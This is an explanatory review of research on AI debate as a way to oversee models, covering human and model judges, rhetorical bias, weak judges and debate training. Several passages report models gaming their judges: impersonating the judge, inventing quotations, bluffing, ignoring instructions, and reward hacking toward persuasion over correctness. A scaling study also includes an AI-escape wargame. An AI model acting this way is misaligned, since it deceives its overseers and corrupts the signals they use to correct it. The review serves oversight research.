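The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues covered ten topics, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. The 507 participants first said what they believed about a topic in general, for instance whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the sample so that roughly half held the false belief. Participants then chose between two specific claims, one true and one false. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim was that it funded research into them and gave up. Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

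| | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The consultant changed more minds than the debate did, but about equally in both directions.

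The 16-point gain is probably too high, because the debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Among the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 doing the reverse. A gain of about ten points is therefore a safer estimate.

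Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After reading about the 1970s ban, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but it is weak evidence. The transfer was also fairly easy, because the debaters had to stick to one general position throughout, so anyone convinced that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer about the accident.

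Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, with no gain in accuracy. After debate it rose less, from 58 to 68, but high confidence was a useful sign that the answer was right. Among judges who were at least 75% confident, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis. Raising the threshold to 85% hardly improved accuracy and left only 28% of the answers. A developer who trained only on those answers would have to pay for almost four judgments for each one used.

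### What 57.6% is worth as a training signal

If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, true answers would win 57.6% of their debates and false ones 42.4%, a gap of about 15 points. That gap is small, but it could be enough if the judges' mistakes were random. If about 115 people were each right 57.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time.

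But Carro and colleagues' data show signs of shared mistakes, which a vote doesn't correct. After the debate, people with the true general belief chose the right claim 70% of the time, up from 62%. People with the false belief improved much more, but from 20% to only 44%. If these figures are accurate, true answers earn more reward than false ones as long as at least 22% of the judges start with the true belief. On a subject that nearly everyone misunderstands, the false answer would earn more. The 44% comes from just 45 people, though, so the real figure could be somewhat above half.

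The judges may also be right less often than the model would be on its own. Carro and colleagues don't report how often Opus 4.5 could pick the right claim unaided, but several weaker models did so about 85% of the time. Such a model wouldn't learn many facts from rewards given by judges who are right 58% of the time. Those rewards would be useful mainly if the model could already pick the right claim but had some reason not to state it.

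Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people using a model can be less accurate than the model alone. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it and 73% for those who also read its arguments for both answers. The arguments could not respond to each other, so this was a very limited form of debate. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

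### Panels of people

To see whether groups judge better than individuals, Carro and colleagues grouped individual verdicts into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study.

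Weighted voting's lead over a simple majority comes from just two of the 72 panels. The benefit of voting itself is about what chance would produce, since three people who are each right 59% of the time and err independently reach 63% by majority vote. Weighted panels were right 86% of the time when most members held the true general belief and 44% of the time when most held the false one.

The researchers assembled these panels afterwards, so the members never spoke to each other. In separate sessions, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but they became more confident. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite claims. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

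### The same debates before model judges

Debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so the debates gave them little new information.

The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. These changes could be due to chance, but the changes were larger and statistically significant when the final question concerned a related claim. A consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy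 from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one.

This pattern may arise because a debate gives every judge some arguments for what the judge already thinks. The pattern didn't hold for every model, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 4% to 20% when assigned the false belief. A model that keeps an assigned belief may also just be following instructions, so these results don't reliably show how a model would treat its own mistakes.

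Discussion could make panels of identical models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, a copy in the minority gave up its answer 26% of the time if it was correct and 18% if it was wrong. In panels that mixed models, wrong minorities gave up their answers more often than correct ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%.

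### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them.

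| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| People who accepted the consensus | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's lead over consultancy was larger among people who accepted the consensus (15 points) than among sceptics (5 points). But debate helped both groups equally, by about 7 points. The lead was larger in the first group because consultants misled them more.

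The consultancy results also show that the truth was more persuasive than falsehood when the advocate had no opponent. When consultants contradicted a judge's initial answer, 75% of the judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer, but 51% of those who had started out right switched to the wrong one.

Debate seems to have worked largely by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who started out very confident and right, 13% changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Debate didn't do better at correcting very confident judges who were wrong. A third of them changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be chance.

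Judges were still overconfident after a debate. Their Brier score, which measures error in stated probabilities (lower is better), was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25.

Each participant judged several claims, so the 448 debate sessions are weaker evidence than sessions with 448 different people would be. The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

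### Rhetoric in detective cases

Unlike the two studies above, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, varied the debaters' rhetoric while keeping the evidence the same. They used four short detective stories whose culprits were known. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most suspected. Only the debaters had the story. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

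In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches to use one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps tying the argument back to facts presented at the start
- logical fallacies, such as offering only two explanations when there are more
- professional-sounding jargon
- extra length

The correct and incorrect sides used the techniques equally often. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side using the technique. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

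The selection of debates may have inflated the shift. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away. The opponent's speeches were also left unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. On the other hand, the techniques were quite crude, and a model trained to win might find better ones.

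In the original debates, without any technique, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That share did not visibly rise when the first speaker used a technique, so the whole shift came from debates in which the second speaker used one. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged the original debates, but it leaves some doubt about whether the techniques help both speakers equally.

Judges who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate were just as likely as other judges to side with the debater using it. Experience judging debates didn't reliably help either, and people very familiar with detective stories identified the culprit less often than people who weren't (42% against 58%). Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a technique such as jargon. They chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), which doesn't help when that side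 is right, and they were no better at finding the culprit.

The most confident judges were right less than half the time, but in Carro and colleagues' experiments confident answers were more reliable. A developer who wanted to weight votes by confidence would therefore need to check that the weighting worked for the type of question being judged.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. In one story, a thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the rest were right in 4 of 16. In another story, physical evidence didn't help, so telling judges to look for it wouldn't always work.

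Judges also did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% against 41%). But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the order may not have caused the difference.

### When rhetoric outweighs truth

Judges were right in about 51% of the original detective debates, so the honest debater had almost no advantage for rhetoric to remove. Accuracy was about the same in the rewritten debates because the rhetorical techniques helped each side equally often. Rhetoric could lower accuracy more if only the dishonest debater used it.

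If the 8.6-point shift carries over to other debates, a technique used only by the dishonest debater would lower the honest debater's win rate by 8.6 points. Judges who would otherwise be right between 50% and 58.6% of the time would then be wrong more often than right. Given the confidence interval, the upper end of that range could be anywhere from about 53% to 64%.

| Debates | Judges' accuracy | If only the dishonest debater used the technique |
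|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 57.6% | 49.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 70.1% | 61.5% |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | 84% | 75.4% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 88% | 79.4% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the damage, because a judge who has seen decisive evidence is harder to move than one who is undecided. The debaters in all four studies may also have already used some rhetoric. The shift would still erase the true answer's advantage on the unfamiliar science questions, but not on the others. If the effects of two techniques added up, which nobody has tested, judges would need to start at about 67% for the true answer to stay ahead.

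Debate can therefore make people more accurate on average and still reward rhetoric. With judges like those in Carro and colleagues' study, switching from a false answer to a true one would raise a debater's win rate by about 15 points, and adding a rhetorical technique would raise it by about 9, so training would encourage both. If a model learned to use the technique equally well on either side, the judges' accuracy would stay about the same, as it did in the detective cases. But if rhetoric was more useful for covering up missing evidence than for presenting good evidence, the dishonest side would gain more from it, and accuracy would fall as the debaters improved.

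## Weaker AI models as judges, and what training does to them

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, and only AI models can supply verdicts in the numbers that training requires. Carro and colleagues analyzed more than 75,000 decisions by AI models, about 150 times as many as by people, and found that debate helped some models and hurt others. Researchers can also choose how weak a model judge is, and can train debaters against it to see what goes wrong.

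In a blog post about their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues predict that developers will use each generation of AI systems to score the next one. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), which is more than anyone could read quickly enough. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results, but models would judge the individual debates.

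### When the judge sees the same material

Most of the early evidence for debate came from questions about stories the judge couldn't read, where the debaters could help just by finding the right quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was at a disadvantage only if it was less capable.

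Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with a more demanding baseline in which the judge answered the question alone, since a debate is useless if the judge does no better with it.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It did much less well against the judge working alone:

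| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden article | Debate compared with answering alone, same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Even with the hidden articles, judges did best when they could read the article for themselves.

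The researchers suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from when the judge and debaters saw the same text. The two judges of intermediate ability most resemble a person supervising a more capable AI, and debate helped them only a little or not at all. This may be because companies train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates.

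The results were more encouraging for debate when the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. That answer was correct for 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. In consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. In debate, where a copy of the model argued the other side, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer but much better at rejecting a wrong one.

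### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026 to study when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A weaker model judged each proposed answer, either with a critic that could agree or disagree, or without one, in open consultancy. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out an abstract rule and produce exactly the right grid of colored squares.

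They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 74%, but its macro-F1 is about 43% because it never rejects a wrong answer.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Judge's gain from debate over consultancy |
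|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | -0.2 points (not significant) |

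The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because consultancy then worked better. Even so, debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings.

In these three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. The judges therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (what psychologists who study jurors call sensitivity), not just more sceptical.

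The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain why debate failed in the other two pairings. Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and gpt-oss-120B's was 8.7 points higher than its judge's, yet debate helped only Qwen3.5-122B's judge. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that better fit the results.

First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was about as good at this as the judge was after seeing only the proposed answer, so the critic had little to add. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

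The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. Suppose a critic objects that a program fails when its input is an empty list. One judge works through the program with an empty list and sees what happens. Another just writes that the critic has raised a serious concern about empty lists, and decides on that basis. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and counted how often it had done its own checking:

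| Judge | Checked for itself in consultancy | Checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges did less checking of their own once they could quote a critic. Checking may also help only if the judge does it well. In the 2024 experiments, asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues guessed that the weaker judges had replaced the debaters' good reasoning with their own worse reasoning.

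Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may also be better at everything involved. The critics in their study were free to agree with the answer and weren't trained to win. A judge that can rely on a well-meaning critic may be much easier to mislead once the critic gains from misleading it.

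Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming tasks, so the benefit didn't come from the extra computing power. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a developer who only needs a verdict could save money by asking for a single critique.

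### How far a judge can fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability grows. They had models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to outwit a monitor. One game is debate, where the monitor is the judge. In the other three, a model hides a flaw in a computer program, plays the secret killer in the party game Mafia, or tries to escape from a fictional AI company in a "wargame".

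The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as a monitor and as an opponent of the monitor. They compared these with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

On most of the debate questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters fooled them no more often. This is good news but not very surprising, since a more capable model also argues better for the truth.

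Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well people could supervise a model 400 points above the one they already trust. The estimates allow for a chain of supervision, in which the trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

| Game | Estimated success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
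| Wargame | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7% for debate means that it would hardly help at this gap in ability, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The estimates for the other games are far lower, but a monitor who plays those games at random almost never wins. Debate's success rate is low partly because every step in the chain has to succeed. With two steps, for example, each would have to succeed about 72% of the time to give an overall success rate of 52%.

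These figures are extrapolations, and the researchers didn't build such a chain. The debates were also simple, with only three rounds and models that were told to win but not trained to. The estimates are more useful as a warning about wide gaps than as a forecast.

### Training with a critic and without one

None of the experiments so far train the debaters, so they can't show how much debaters would learn to hack the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models trained through self-play on grade-school math problems, against a judge with no answer key, raised the judge's pass rate from about 72% to 94%, while their accuracy stayed at about 20%. The experiment held accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning, so a normal model would have had more chance to improve, but the judge clearly rewarded something other than correct answers.

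Kenton and colleagues tested whether adding a critic prevents this. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The model wrote solutions in the role of Alice and critiques of them in the role of Bob. Each role's reward was its share of the votes from a fixed judge. The judge voted on whether Alice's final answer was correct, not on her reasoning. Both roles could reason in private before writing, and Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

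The researchers used the answer key only for measurement, except in one run where they put it in place of the judge to estimate how well the model could do with perfect rewards. They also ran the same training without Bob.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
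| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Peak accuracy improved by only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but the evidence is weaker than this makes it look. They acknowledge that the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and they ran debate only four times and the baseline three times.

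More importantly, accuracy stayed high. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that works only if training stops at the right moment is of little use.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was correct. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems to be flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge hadn't changed, so the new style of solution must have caused this.

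With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob often correctly pointed out steps she had skipped. He also quibbled about wording, for example asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the votes.

Kenton and colleagues think that tricks like impersonation spread quickly because they work on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with certain kinds. Their results are consistent with this. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded by the answer key did considerably worse on new problems than on practiced ones. A model rewarded by the judge kept much more of its success on new problems, because it had partly learned how to persuade the judge.

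The rewards also overrode the model's instructions. In one test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she soon learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Training overrode helpful instructions too. In most runs, Bob was supposed to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did.

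The researchers acknowledge that the test with Alice is mild, because a model may give up an instruction more easily than a goal it learned in earlier training.

### When the critic fools the judge

In the early experiments without word limits, Bob dominated by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the blog post by Kenton and colleagues. They now expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

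The word limits worked, but they are crude. A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from explaining a real error. Even within 150 words, he began to use bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, though Alice's accuracy held up.

Kenton and colleagues aren't too worried about an unfair critic. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney", who should argue as strongly as he can whether or not his client is guilty. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies never reach a user. That is reasonable as long as the lies don't spoil Alice's training. But the same model plays both roles, and the experiments don't measure whether rewarding it for bluffing as Bob makes it less honest in other situations.

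Alice can also get useful rewards when the critic is unfair. Suppose Bob is so persuasive that the judge votes for only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so Alice learns to solve problems. She stops learning only if Bob's attacks work equally well against correct and wrong solutions.

This may explain a result that at first seems to contradict Google's. In 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training, but the solutions still became more accurate.

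Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its problems and recognize most faulty solutions before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Google experiment, the model had room to improve at both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

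This explanation is plausible because when nearly all the solutions are correct, a critic that has to attack them can win only with false objections, which training then reinforces. If a third of the solutions are wrong, it can win quite often by finding real errors. The word limits probably mattered too, since the Google critics also fooled the judge when they had no limit. The two teams used different models, judges and problems, so their results can't show how much each factor contributed.

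Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge limited Bob's progress. They trained only Bob, using the answer key. He learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. He could recognize errors, but convincing the judge was much harder. This resembles Elasky and colleagues' second condition, that the judge must be able and willing to use what the critic tells it.

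### What a rebuttal can repair

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this judge faster than before. Adding Bob as a critic helped, but he now relied on blatant bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him.

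Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge harder to fool. Alice's accuracy then almost matched what she achieved with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. She learned to write her replies in capital letters and accuse Bob of dishonesty, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematical details.

In early tests with the stronger Google judge, a rebuttal made no difference, and Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing. Both results make sense if a rebuttal is useful mainly for exposing a critic's lies. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics in a way that rewarded lying, and the stronger Google judge was harder to fool.

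Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this with a substitute for training that takes less computing. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The researchers then favored the texts that scored best with the judge. Like training, this method makes winning arguments more common, but it doesn't change the model.

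On the programming problems, favoring the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered the solutions' accuracy, but it raised their accuracy when the judge also read a critique of each one. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles but did harm in formal mathematics. Choosing the most effective critiques was hardly better than using ordinary ones.

If that holds for real training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching a model to win arguments. But in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that Alice was no better off with critics that hadn't trained alongside her than with no critic, and was sometimes worse off.

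The methods may explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment's procedure picks the best of a limited set of texts for each problem separately, so it can't show a model gradually discovering a trick that works on every problem. An untrained critic may catch ordinary mistakes well enough but miss a new trick. The effects of better critiques were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

### Whether the gap or the judge matters more

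Weakening the judge in the Google experiment widened the gap between it and Alice and also made it worse at its job, so either change could explain why Alice's tricks fooled it sooner. If the gap determines how quickly a judge is fooled, developers need a better judge each time the model improves. If the judge's own ability matters more, a judge that is hard enough to fool could supervise a series of stronger models.

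Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training models without a critic. The two models were very small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They solved grade-school math problems, and eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters assessed their solutions, in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning.

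Wang measured how badly each judge was doing by comparing the wrong answers it accepted with those it had accepted before training:

```
share fooled = (wrong answers accepted now - wrong answers accepted at first)
               / (1 - wrong answers accepted at first)
```

For example, one judge with 3 billion parameters accepted about 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 86% later. By this measure, training led it to accept about 80% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected.

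The answers that fooled judges were mostly fluent solutions with a simple mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

The main test compared two pairings of a judge and the model it supervised. The first judge had 3 billion parameters, about six times as many as its model, and the second had 7 billion, about five times as many as its model. The model fooled the first judge after about 26 training steps and the second after about 90. If relative size or skill decided the outcome, the first judge should have taken at least as long to fool. The first judge was smaller in absolute terms and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

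Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at this before training ended up less badly fooled (correlation of -0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at -0.30, and could easily be zero. But 12 combinations aren't enough to show that the judge's ability is the better predictor. Neither the judge's ability nor the gap was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking. Wang also tried to predict the results for three new judges in advance, but the test was inconclusive.

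The bigger limitation is that almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they supervised, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. Wang tested only one smaller judge, and it solved problems about as well as the model it supervised. After training, the models fooled both this judge and the slightly larger one Wang compared it with almost completely, so the comparison could hardly show whether the smaller judge did worse. Hacking may still get worse when the judge is much weaker than the model.

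Size was also a poor guide to how easily judges from different model families were fooled. Within a family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge was fooled 37% of the time, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

Even with a judge that stayed fairly reliable, training did little to improve the models' mathematics. No combination raised accuracy by more than 4 points on average, while training the larger model with the answer key raised it by 5.4. Training with one of the weakest judges reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%.

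## Which rules restore the balance

Courts have some rules that help a weaker party and others that protect a jury from evidence it might misjudge. Most of these rules have a counterpart in AI debate. The two kinds solve different problems, because giving both sides equally good lawyers doesn't help a juror who can't follow either of them.

### Making the advocates equal

Philadelphia's public defenders had investigators and some money for expert witnesses, and their clients got far fewer life sentences than clients of appointed counsel. The nearest equivalent in debate is to give both sides the same model, computing time and number of drafts. Doing so costs a developer little, while a court has to pay for a second legal team. The evidence for this rule is fairly strong, because in Khan and colleagues' tournament a large enough gap between two models could cancel the advantage of being right.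 But equal models can still make the same mistake or both miss a well-hidden flaw.

American prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defense. In most debate experiments, both sides read the same text, so they have no documents to hand over. But a debater can still hide its discarded drafts, as the insurer in the storm-damage example hid its higher appraisals. A disclosure rule could let the opponent read those drafts. This idea is untested, and a debater trained under such a rule might learn to keep its weak points out of the drafts too.

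Experimenters can run every debate twice, reversing the positions the second time. Carro and colleagues presented each of their 100 pairs of claims in both orders, which gave them 200 debates. This precaution matters because judges can strongly prefer one position. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models gave 71.7% of 60 debates to the side opposing the motion, even though the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics.

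Swapping the speaking order removes an unfair advantage but gives the judges no new information. If speaking order caused the whole difference that Liu and colleagues found in the detective cases (63% accuracy against 41%), running each debate in both orders would make 52% of the verdicts correct. That is barely better than chance, and the developer would pay for twice as many judgments.

Courts also limit the length of written arguments. Word limits restrained the critic in Google's training experiment, but they could cut off the explanation of a subtle error.

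### Evidence the judge can check

In an American court, someone who presents a document as evidence usually has to show that it is what they say it is. In the hidden-story debates, software did this automatically by marking genuine quotations. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate, extends the idea to links to scientific papers and to code that the judge can run.

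Judges did very well in the experiments with marked quotations, but it's unclear how much the marking contributed, since honest debaters also won when Khan and colleagues switched it off. Judges may also fail to use the evidence properly. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in their debates, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round before deciding, both after the first round and after changing their minds. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in their human debates, the judge had ended the debate immediately after switching sides.

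An experiment with invented continents suggests that checking a few facts can make a judge worse. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three continents, with details of their politics and history, and then wrote 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had left one state economically stronger or weaker than its rival.

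Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and hadn't read the description. It could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the larger model, whether the text supported particular statements. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With three debates per question, there were 318 debates in all, and this is how often the dishonest debater won:

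| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

One or two checks made the larger judge more than four times as likely to choose the wrong answer. The effect on the smaller judge was proportionally weaker, and the difference between no checks and one could be due to chance.

The experimenter then read the debates that the judges had decided correctly without fact-checks but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had answered "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text implied that the government had paid but never mentioned a dispute, so "not addressed" would have been a better answer.

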